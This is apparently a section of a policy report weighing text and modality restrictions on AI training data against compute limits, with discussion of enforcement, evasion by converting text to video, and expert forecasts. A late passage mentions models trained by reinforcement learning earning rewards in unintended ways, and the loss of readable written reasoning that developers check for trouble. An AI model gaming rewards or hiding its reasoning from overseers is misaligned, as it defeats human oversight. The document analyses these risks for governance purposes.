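In almost every case, developers still had another way to teach their models what the restricted data would have taught. They had old copies of blocked websites, could find the articles republished on other sites, and could buy books and licenses from publishers. A strict text restriction would have to close all of these routes at once, because closing one has little effect while the others are open. The harm from a complete ban could therefore be far greater than the sum of the small losses researchers have measured so far.

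The industry's growth would also have hidden a modest delay. Since 2023 developers have bought far more chips, improved their training methods and learned to get more out of reinforcement learning. If blocked websites had set every developer back two months, the delay probably wouldn't be visible in the record of new models, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the blocks. The controlled comparisons avoid this problem, but those described here used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

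Some restrictions mainly affected which companies had the data. Shayne Longpre, who led both audits, told 404 Media that a gap was already appearing between companies that could afford licenses and everyone else. Reddit, for example, has allowed some AI companies to train on its discussions and blocked others. This fits the earlier objection that license requirements favor giant companies, and the disadvantage extends to university researchers as well as smaller competitors. A ban that companies could not avoid by paying would affect the leading ones too, but none of them has yet had to build a model under such a ban.

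## Whether a rule based on modality could be written and enforced

Lawmakers could probably write a workable rule for some specialized data, such as experimental results about dangerous viruses, because few people produce or need it. A rule against training on text would be much harder to write and enforce, because copies of text are everywhere and anyone can turn it into sound, pictures or numbers. A rule allowing only text would be easier to check, but experiments suggest it would hardly delay general ability. Inspectors could verify a limit on compute more easily than a ban on text, so a data rule would be most useful for the cases a compute limit misses.

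### Rules that already mention modality

The United States and the European Union have both used modality in rules on AI, though neither restricted what developers may train on. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about their training plans for their most powerful models, the security of the models' parameters and the results of safety tests. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025).

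A lower threshold for biology makes sense if a small biological model can be dangerous. The weak point was the word "primarily", because the order did not say how to measure the biological share. A company planning to train a model on DNA alone, using 10²⁴ operations, could add slightly more text than DNA and argue that the training was no longer primarily biological. The compute would roughly double but stay far below 10²⁶, and the model would still learn from all the DNA.

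The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and modality helps decide which models count as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training must have taken more than 10²³ operations, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Most of the experimental evidence is consistent with that claim.

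The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training took. The Commission also changed the conditions during drafting. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the conditions proposed in an earlier paper were 10²² operations and the ability to generate text or images. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smaller examples, which came from academic and nonprofit groups, were not typical of the models it wanted to cover.

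The European test is based on what a model produces, which is much easier to check than what it learned from. An official can type a request into a finished model and see whether it answers in words, but can't tell from the answer whether the model learned those words from books, subtitles or recorded conversations.

### Controls on biological data

Some researchers want to restrict access to certain biological data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting data about pathogens (organisms that cause disease) into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type of data is likely to help a model gain dangerous abilities. Each level would have its own technical restrictions. They also propose rules for newly created data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which the group published in *Science* the same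 year, recommends that governments, research funders and other organizations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data.

*Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with one of the researchers, estimates that the levels would restrict only about 1% of biological data. A tomato's genome would stay open to everyone, while a similar file about a virus might not. The proposal would therefore restrict data based on both its modality and what it describes.

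A rule based on modality has a reasonable chance of working. Much of the data that links a virus's genes to its behavior comes from experiments that few laboratories can perform, and a funder can set conditions before the work begins. Withheld data also seems hard to replace, judging by the poor results of the DNA model whose developers left out viruses that infect people. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, describes growing support among experts for "managed access" to high-risk data, which requires people to meet certain conditions before they can use it.

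Data that is already public is much harder to control. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, so as a text file it is smaller than most photographs, and many people have copies. Controls can also hinder the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposed levels but asks how they would have worked early in the pandemic. Vaccine developers began with the published sequence, so even a few days of checking applicants might have delayed their work.

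### Why text is hard to define

A ban on text would need a precise definition because companies would look for whatever it left out. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, makes this argument about bans on advanced AI in general. It calls for thresholds as clear as the exact quantities in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Otherwise, company lawyers will find ways to obey the wording while defeating its purpose, as they do with taxes. A ban on text would be easier to evade than a limit on plutonium because a simple program can convert text into harmless-looking data that works equally well for training, while nobody can convert plutonium into a harmless-looking material that works equally well in a bomb.

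The Commission counts computer code as text. Mathematical proofs, tables of temperatures, records of chess games and DNA sequences also usually consist of letters, digits and symbols. A ban that covered them all would stop work on weather forecasting and medicine that lawmakers probably want to protect.

But exemptions would create loopholes. If the law exempted tables of numbers, a developer could store a novel as a table by replacing each character with its standard computer code, in which a capital W is 87. Exempting code would also let prose through, because programmers write comments in ordinary prose, and a program can consist of little more than the text of a book and an instruction to print it.

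A text-only rule has a similar problem, since a program can store any photograph as a long string of letters. But these strings look nothing like ordinary writing, so software could easily find them. An inspector could also test the finished model on new photographs, because a model that describes them accurately has almost certainly trained on images. However, a text-only rule would delay general AI less than the other rules would.

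### A ban on text that allows video

Suppose a law prohibits training on text but allows video, and a developer has a one-hour chemistry lecture with slides and a caption file. The developer has to delete the captions, but the audio still contains the lecturer's words and the video still shows the formulas. Speech recognition software could convert the audio into about 12,000 tokens of text. If the law prohibits training on the transcript, the developer can make a video of it displayed on a screen.

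The same method works for books and web pages. A program could show a different page in every frame. At 24 frames a second, an hour of video would hold 86,400 pages. If each page held 500 words, or about 670 tokens, the 10 trillion tokens of text that OpenAI declared as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra would fit into about 174,000 hours of video. That is less than a fifth of the video hours the company declared. Training on the pages as pictures would probably take more compute than training on text files.

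Lawmakers could respond with a broader definition, but each one has its own problem.

| What the law prohibits | What the developer can still use from the lecture | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text files | All the sound and pictures, including the slides | Anyone can turn text into video |
| Text files and visible writing | The sound, and pictures without writing | Software can read prohibited books aloud, and many harmless videos show a sign or a label |
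| Language in any form | Silent pictures without writing | The law removes nearly every video in which people talk |

The broadest definition would delay AI the most, because it would leave no easy way to convert text into a permitted form. But it would ban all language from training data, including sign language, and inspectors would need software to check every video frame and every second of sound. The law would also have to cover vision and speech encoders that learned from text, because a developer could use one to process videos that contain no words.

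Inspectors could use a model's abilities as evidence that a company had broken a ban on training with text. Speech-only models are still so weak that a new model that writes working software was almost certainly trained on text or built from a model that was. This test would miss any model that the company kept secret. It would also fail for a partial ban, because a model trained on half of the available text is almost as good as one trained on all of it.

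### Why data is harder to control than chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for controlling compute instead of data. Large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical objects, a government can keep people from getting them, and it can also measure how much computing they do. Only a few companies design advanced chips, manufacture them or make the machines used to manufacture them.

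Data has few of these advantages. Copying it costs almost nothing, and one developer's use doesn't reduce the supply for others. At about five bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens come to roughly 160 terabytes, which would fit on six 30-terabyte hard disks. An inspector would have almost no chance of finding six hidden disks. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, and an inspector has a good chance of finding a building full of chips.

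A ban would also come too late to remove the text people already have. Companies, universities and hobbyists have stored copies of public collections such as C4, and no government could be sure that everyone had obeyed an order to delete them. Barnett describes the same difficulty with trained models. The parameters of the best open models take up about one terabyte, and he thinks it may be impossible to prove to other countries that no copies remain.

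After a ban on text, a developer could use an old model to write new training material, or continue training the model itself on permitted video. In the second case, the new training data would contain no text, but the model would keep much of what it had learned from text before the ban. To prevent this, the law would have to stop people from building on models they can already run on their own computers.

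Synthetic data adds another enforcement problem. A company can produce it inside its own data center without buying or downloading anything, so outsiders may see no sign of it.

### The case for governing data anyway

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur's *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024, revised 2025) accepts that data is easy to copy and hide but argues that governments have neglected it. Removing dangerous material from training data can stop a model from learning it, whereas tests of the finished model may miss a dangerous ability. Governments also cannot yet reliably monitor what companies do with the chips they already own, and must keep lowering compute thresholds as training methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues expect good data to become scarce, which they think would give governments some control over how fast companies build larger models.

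The first of five recommended measures is the canary token, a random string hidden in a document with dangerous content. The document's owner registers the string with a regulator, who privately gives developers a list of strings to look for. Developers must then search their data and remove any document that contains a listed string. This would help careful developers, but a dishonest one could use the list to delete the strings and keep the documents.

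The other measures resemble existing rules for banks and hospitals. Companies that sell data would verify the identity of large customers, and both they and developers would report their datasets to an auditor. Developers would have to filter out harmful material using a government agency's criteria, and protect their datasets and the programs that generate synthetic data from theft. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with canary tokens to measure unauthorized use. They would then add reporting and customer checks, and turn to filtering and security rules only if necessary.

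Most of these measures suit a narrow restriction better than a ban on text. Hidden strings and filters are useful when prohibited material makes up a small part of a collection. Customer checks can limit access to data that developers have to buy, but not to web pages that anyone can copy. A ban on text would depend mainly on companies telling the truth in their reports. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that synthetic data could eventually replace most human data, and that developers could generate it secretly.

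The argument about scarcity is less convincing than the one about dangerous subjects, because repetition and reinforcement learning can make up for a moderate shortage of human text.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) criticizes rules based on compute or model size. It compares two models on a test in which a model is given a picture and a phrase and must mark the object the phrase describes. Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4, while UniLSeg, a more specialized model with only 170 million, scored 81.7. The paper concludes that regulators should consider the size and content of datasets as well as the size of models.

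This is a good reason to pay attention to specialized data, but a small model's success at one task does not show that a data rule could delay general AI. Gupta and colleagues also count the information a model receives during use as data. A rule about training would not restrict that information, so a user could give a model a document on a subject missing from its training and ask it to apply the contents.

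Caputo wants regulators to monitor several inputs, including data, because compute thresholds become less useful if companies find other ways to improve their models. But he thinks controls on data may work for specialized data and not for general progress. He wrote in early 2025, when larger pretraining runs seemed to be producing disappointing results. Pretraining has since sped up, but his distinction still fits the evidence. Specialized data may have only a few sources, while models can learn the same general knowledge from millions of overlapping documents.

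### What an inspector could check

An inspector enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ operations can estimate the largest training run a data center could have done by counting its AI chips and checking how long they have been running, without reading any data. If a data center has 1,000 chips and each can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the limit.

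To enforce a data rule, an inspector has to know what data the chips processed. This is fairly easy if the company hands over the real dataset. If 1% of the documents are prohibited, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If one document in a million is prohibited, the inspector needs a sample of about 4.6 million for the same chance, which software could still search. But a company could hand over a clean dataset and train on a different one.

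Hausenloy and colleagues mention proof-of-training-data, a possible solution that Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described in 2023. The developer keeps a record of the data and the training program, and saves copies of the model at several points in training. An inspector then repeats parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one saved copy to the next. This can give good evidence that a particular model came from particular data, but it cannot show that the developer trained no other models. To show that, the inspector would have to account for the use of all the developer's chips.

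A reliable data rule would therefore need much of the same monitoring as a compute limit, plus access to datasets that companies treat as trade secrets. The table compares the two.

| | Compute limit | Ban on text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What inspectors must find | Large groups of chips | Files on any disk, and models that learned from text |
| What they must measure | Number of chips and running time | The content of all training data |
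| How a developer might evade it | Spread training over many small sites | Convert text to another form or use an old model |
| What weakens it over time | Methods that need less compute | Synthetic data and methods that need less text |

Compute limits could weaken much faster than they would if efficiency tripled each year, as estimated earlier. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60 times a year. At that rate, a training run limited to 10²⁴ operations could, after one year, achieve what used to take 6 × 10²⁵. He therefore thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research.

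*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives another reason to expect small developers to catch up. It calculates that if one developer multiplies its training spending by about 3.6 each year while another always spends $1,000, the difference in their models' loss grows at first and then shrinks. This happens because extra compute helps less and less, while both developers benefit from better chips and methods. The researchers are unsure whether this holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If it does, developers too small for a compute limit to cover could slowly approach the leaders. A ban on text would probably not stop them, since inspectors would have even more trouble checking the data on thousands of small computers.

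### What a data rule could add to a compute limit

A data rule would probably add little to a compute limit meant to slow general AI. If inspectors can see every large training run, governments can cause more delay by lowering the limit, without having to define text or search for copies of it. By the earlier formula, removing 99% of text would cause a delay of about 3.3 years. At the threefold yearly rate, lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to about 2.7 × 10²² operations would cause a similar delay.

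A data rule could be more useful for exceptions to the limit, such as the one for medical technology in MIRI's draft treaty. Barnett notes that such an exception would require inspectors to verify that the chips were running only approved work. A project's purpose is hard to verify because one model can serve several purposes. A condition that a model may train only on protein sequences would be easier to check, since inspectors could compare samples of the training data with public databases and test whether the model could answer questions in English. Yudkowsky's exception for biology AI had a similar condition but named the data to exclude. A list of permitted data would be safer because lawmakers would not have to anticipate every form that text can take.

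Controls on data could also cover small, specialized models. Sastry and colleagues warn that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous in a narrow field, and a compute limit low enough to catch them would burden many harmless projects. Restricting a few dangerous datasets would affect far fewer people. Even supporters of a halt have not settled which controls might help besides compute limits and better security, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists this as an open research question. Access rules for pathogen data are a plausible answer for biology, but they would need to come soon, because any dataset published openly in the meantime will be almost impossible to withdraw.

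## Expert arguments about how AI development would respond

Experts disagree about whether AI can match people by learning from text alone. If it also needs video or physical experience, a rule allowing only text could hold it back for a long time, while a restriction on text might matter much less. If text is enough, restricting text could cause the long delay, and a text-only rule might matter much less. Experts also disagree about whether developers who lost one source of data would find a better approach or lose interest. These arguments are weaker evidence than experiments, and recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow.

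### Learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, thinks language models are essentially a dead end. In an April lecture, he called the industry's hope that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

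He repeated the argument in Seoul in October. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but that understanding the real world is not easy. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He accepted that language models are good at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences.

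LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system could then compare plans before acting. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build such models from images, video, audio and scientific data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) explains that AMI's models are designed to predict a compressed summary of the data instead of every pixel or word. A model given video of a falling cup would have to predict that the cup breaks, but not the shape of each piece.

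*Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, from the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, reports that LeCun also compares the amount of data a language model learns from with the amount a child receives through sight. A typical language model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 terabytes, although the site gives the total as nearly 100.

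However, bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can gain from data. A recording of a sentence takes up far more bytes than the written sentence but conveys little more information. Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind at about the age of one, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. His case is evidence that people can learn to reason without sight, but he could still touch and handle things, so it doesn't show that they can do so without physical experience.

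Self-driving cars give LeCun's argument only partial support. According to Transformer, Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, while the article's writer qualified for a Florida license after 50 hours of supervised practice. At 30 miles an hour, that distance takes about 6.7 million hours, more than 130,000 times as long as the writer practiced. Waymo's system learns from cameras and other sensors, so a shortage of visual data cannot explain the difference. The system apparently needs a better way of learning, which LeCun also wants and which a rule restricting modalities would not prohibit.

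### The embodiment argument

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that general intelligence has to come from interacting with the world. He says artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be able to do tasks such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food, and he doubts that words or other symbols can fully represent such problems.

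Some researchers think a language model builds an internal picture of the world as it learns to predict text. As evidence, they cite a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could work out where the pieces were from the network's internal numbers. Spiegel replies that Othello moves completely determine the board, whereas a description in words does not completely determine the state of a kitchen. The network had also learned rules that sometimes fail, such as treating one square as empty because another square came first in the list.

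He suspects that language models handle meaning in a similar way. People know that a fridge cannot be in an apple because they know how big each one is. A model could get this right with a very detailed grammar that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not "the fridge is in the apple". With enough text, it could learn millions of such rules and sound as if it understood.

Spiegel objects to processing each modality separately and joining the results, because people read, see and move using overlapping abilities. More video would not resolve this objection. He would prefer one system of perception for text, images and video, and one system of action for writing, handling objects and moving around. Developers have far less data for training such a system than the web provides in text. A ban on robot recordings would worsen the shortage, but a robot could still learn by trial and error, and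 lawmakers would have to decide whether its own experience counted as restricted data.

Spiegel's conclusion depends largely on his definition of AGI. Under that definition, a system that can do the work of an AI company's whole research staff is not AGI if it cannot wash dishes. His doubts about understanding also look less convincing in mathematics. Benjamin Todd writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If models do this with shallow rules about symbols, then such rules are enough to do much of what people feared only AGI could do.

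Experience may matter for office work too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated whether the outside world limits the speed of AI development. Narayanan thinks an AI that books travel has to learn from mistakes in real organizations, which takes time and patient customers. Cotra asked whether a model could learn the necessary skills from games, code and simulations instead. Narayanan agreed that if one could, it would count strongly against his view.

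There is some sign of such transfer. Anthropic's models have improved at the video game *Pokémon Red* over successive generations, apparently without training on it, although a skeptic suspects that the improvement comes from practice at operating computers. Either way, restricting data by modality would not fit Narayanan's concern very well, because records of office work contain both text and screenshots.

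### The view that text is enough

In a book excerpt published in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright explains that language models develop detailed representations of word meanings just by getting better at predicting the next word, without being given a dictionary. He quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that such systems have a lot of linguistic knowledge that people did not put in. This suggests that a model can learn to use the word "dog" properly without seeing a dog.

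A model might even learn from text to do things that the text's writers could not. An online essay gives the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict them, which is much harder. The example shows that predicting human writing can take more ability than humans have. It does not show that real models learn everything that perfect prediction would require, and even perfect prediction cannot recover what the text leaves out.

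*The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, a blog post by a researcher in multimodal learning, takes a position between these views. The author thinks adding images has not made models better at reasoning in text, because captions leave out too much visual detail. For example, a caption of more than 90 words for one landscape photograph omits the pattern of the ripples and the shapes of the rocks. Video and sound match each other without captions, since a door slams in both at the same moment, so the author expects them to replace text as the main training material within five to ten years. Most controlled experiments support the claim about images, though Moonshot's report of better text scores after visual training may be an exception.

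Each view has different implications for policy. The table shows the likely effects on AI that can do everything people can, including physical work.

| What such AI needs | Text-only rule | Text restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World models that learn from video and sensors (LeCun) | Long delay | Little direct delay |
| Physical interaction (Spiegel) | Long delay if the rule also covers a robot's own experience | Little direct delay |
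| Nothing that text cannot teach | Little delay | Long delay |

For mathematics and programming, the evidence supports the third view, since text-only models have come close to the best multimodal ones. LeCun would probably not dispute this, so his argument gives little reason to expect a text-only rule to delay software that speeds up AI research. Such software could help people build world models as soon as the rule ended. If the blog post is right about video, the rule would hinder developers more over the next decade.

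### Whether a restriction would redirect research

In an online discussion about obstructing the construction of data centers, one commenter argued that hindering language models now could backfire by making companies look for other methods while they still have the money and staff. The commenter thought that language models would probably never become AGI by themselves. If so, companies are devoting enormous sums and most of a generation's research talent to something that will disappoint them. Investors might then lose interest around 2030 to 2032, when companies will no longer be able to expand computing so quickly, and hardly anyone would fund AGI research for years afterwards.

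But language models might also be helping other approaches to AI. They have attracted so much money to the field that even neglected approaches may receive more than they otherwise would, and researchers working on those approaches can use the models to write code. A ban would also signal that society did not want AGI in any form, which might discourage investors and scientists more than a commercial failure would. The commenter could not decide between the two accounts but supported obstruction anyway, suspecting that the argument for letting companies continue with their mistake was too clever.

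Several people replied that the alternatives need chips too. One cited measurements of how much less compute transformers need than LSTMs, an older kind of network. The advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the advantage would be more than 10,000-fold. Researchers with little compute might therefore overlook a new design that would be far better at large scale.

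This reply supports limits on compute much better than it supports restrictions on data. If text were restricted, companies would keep all their chips and have an immediate reason to use them on video, robots and reinforcement learning. A rule allowing only text data would instead keep money in language models and away from the world models that LeCun wants. If he is right, that rule would delay human-level AI more than a restriction on text would.

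Even without such a rule, companies have started looking for alternatives. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. In March 2026, Gary Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quoted OpenAI's chief executive as betting that researchers could, with AI's help, find another architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was. A text restriction would speed up a search already under way, so it would redirect less research than the commenter feared.

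In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates how soon the search for a new paradigm might succeed. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common version, if the last great advance was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the formula gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

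Alexander expects new methods to catch up quickly because companies could run them on chips they already own. If language models stopped improving, he thinks companies would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue at the old pace. His estimate relies on a single gap between advances in each case, and people could reasonably choose different advances. It also assumes that the new method would have data to learn from. A company could move its chips from text to speech in a day, but speech models would still need about a hundred times as much data as text models.

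Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on a forum, hesitated to publish doubts about language models because they might prompt companies to look for new ideas. Ruthenis thinks reinforcement learning greatly improves only skills where answers are easy to check, and that other skills improve as fast as companies can pay experts to write examples. Ruthenis also thinks AI's recent results in mathematics laboriously combine known methods and contain no new concepts. If Ruthenis is right, restricting human-written text would mostly slow the skills that need experts' examples, while mathematics, hacking and routine AI research would continue to improve.

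Some readers doubted that this distinction would prevent a catastrophe. One thought many small improvements to AI methods could add up to a system better than people at everything. Another replied that companies could assign a thousand automated researchers to find a better architecture, even if language models never became AGI themselves.

A reader of Ruthenis's comment also proposed testing how well a model can make up for missing text. Developers would remove everything about general relativity from a large model's training data, then give the finished model a textbook on the subject and assign it graduate-level research tasks. The reader expected the model to fail. If it failed, removing a difficult subject from training could have a lasting effect, but if it succeeded, a user could undo the removal by uploading one book.

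A weak restriction might still be useful as a first step. One participant in the data center discussion hoped for a treaty that would ban something specific and state that its purpose was to prevent AGI. Governments could then extend the ban whenever they found a gap. But they can also abandon first steps, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order.

### Reinforcement learning and alignment

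A shortage of human text might make AI harder to control. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant was most worried about a system trained by reinforcement learning that either had never learned from human culture or had reasoned its way out of it. Language models at least begin by imitating people, whose values are familiar. A developer with too little text would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended.

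The commenter who described the two possible responses to obstruction gave this argument little weight. The argument usually assumes that developers have to align only the friendly character a language model plays in conversation. If the system behind the character has goals of its own, imitating people may provide little protection.

The added risk depends on the restriction. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning without any shortage of text, so a rule that removed half of their text would probably change little, while a complete ban on text would change much more. Current reasoning models work through problems in words, which developers can read for signs of trouble. One of Ruthenis's readers was optimistic about humanity's chances of keeping control as long as this written reasoning stayed faithful and models had no lasting memory. A model that had never learned a language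 could not reason in words, so developers could not check it this way.

### The 2023 forecast of a text shortage

A commenter on *My AI Predictions 2023* (October 2023) expected training runs costing more than $2 billion to use up the remaining text within two to four years. If these runs did not produce AGI and nobody found a way to make useful synthetic data on that scale, the commenter expected companies to turn to other modalities and thought progress might slow for years. The commenter saw significant hope for regulation mainly in this scenario.

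Others expected developers to find substitutes. They suggested programs whose output a computer could test, virtual environments, and existing text to which a language model had added explanations. One proposed paying a billion people to write 100 pages each about what they knew best. At 670 tokens a page, that would produce 67 trillion tokens, about twice DeepSeek-V4's corpus. If each page took half an hour and writers earned $10 an hour, it would cost $500 billion. The original commenter replied that new ideas take an unpredictable time to develop, so there was no reason to expect them to arrive when developers needed them.

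The forecast runs until late 2027, but progress has not slowed so far. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and pretraining sped up in early 2026. Text has probably not run out either, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of the supply. The commenter made the forecast conditional, and developers did find a way to produce useful training material, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The expected link between a slowdown and regulation also looks doubtful, because rapid progress seems at least as likely to make politicians act. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, the same month as the Millennium Prize result, although one bill is weak evidence.

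### How well experts have predicted progress

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The table gives examples, including Todd's own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
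| Score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
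| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Todd says some of his forecasts were too low because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

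Forecasters who underestimated how quickly developers would improve their methods may also underestimate how quickly developers would adapt to a data restriction. This is only a weak reason to expect shorter delays, because developers made all this progress with plenty of text, which does not show that they could do well without it.

Faster progress also makes each month of delay matter more. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, or six points a month, so a two-month delay would have held it back by about 12 points. But legislation does not move faster when AI progress does. The earlier formula gives an 11-day delay for losing half of all text, which is barely enough time for one round of hearings.

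The value of delaying advanced AI by a few months depends on how suddenly its dangers appear. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to improve AI, leaving the rest of the world with little warning and only a few years to react. A short delay could then be valuable if it came at the right time. Narayanan expects AI's effects to spread gradually over decades. If AI made it easier to create a dangerous virus, he would rather screen orders for the necessary materials than pause AI development.

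No survey or forecasting model appears to have estimated how long any data restriction would delay advanced AI. Forecasters have, however, considered limits on computing. One participant in the data center discussion cited the AI Futures Model, which projects AI progress, as evidence that well-timed computing limits could slow that progress fourfold.

AI forecasters might eventually supply the missing estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. To estimate a delay, they would have to predict what would happen if a government adopted a particular rule. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI was significantly worse at such conditional questions, and it is preparing a new test. Even an accurate answer could be misleading, because governments are more likely to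 restrict training data when AI is already advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters might then correctly predict faster progress in a world with the restriction, even if the restriction itself slowed it.
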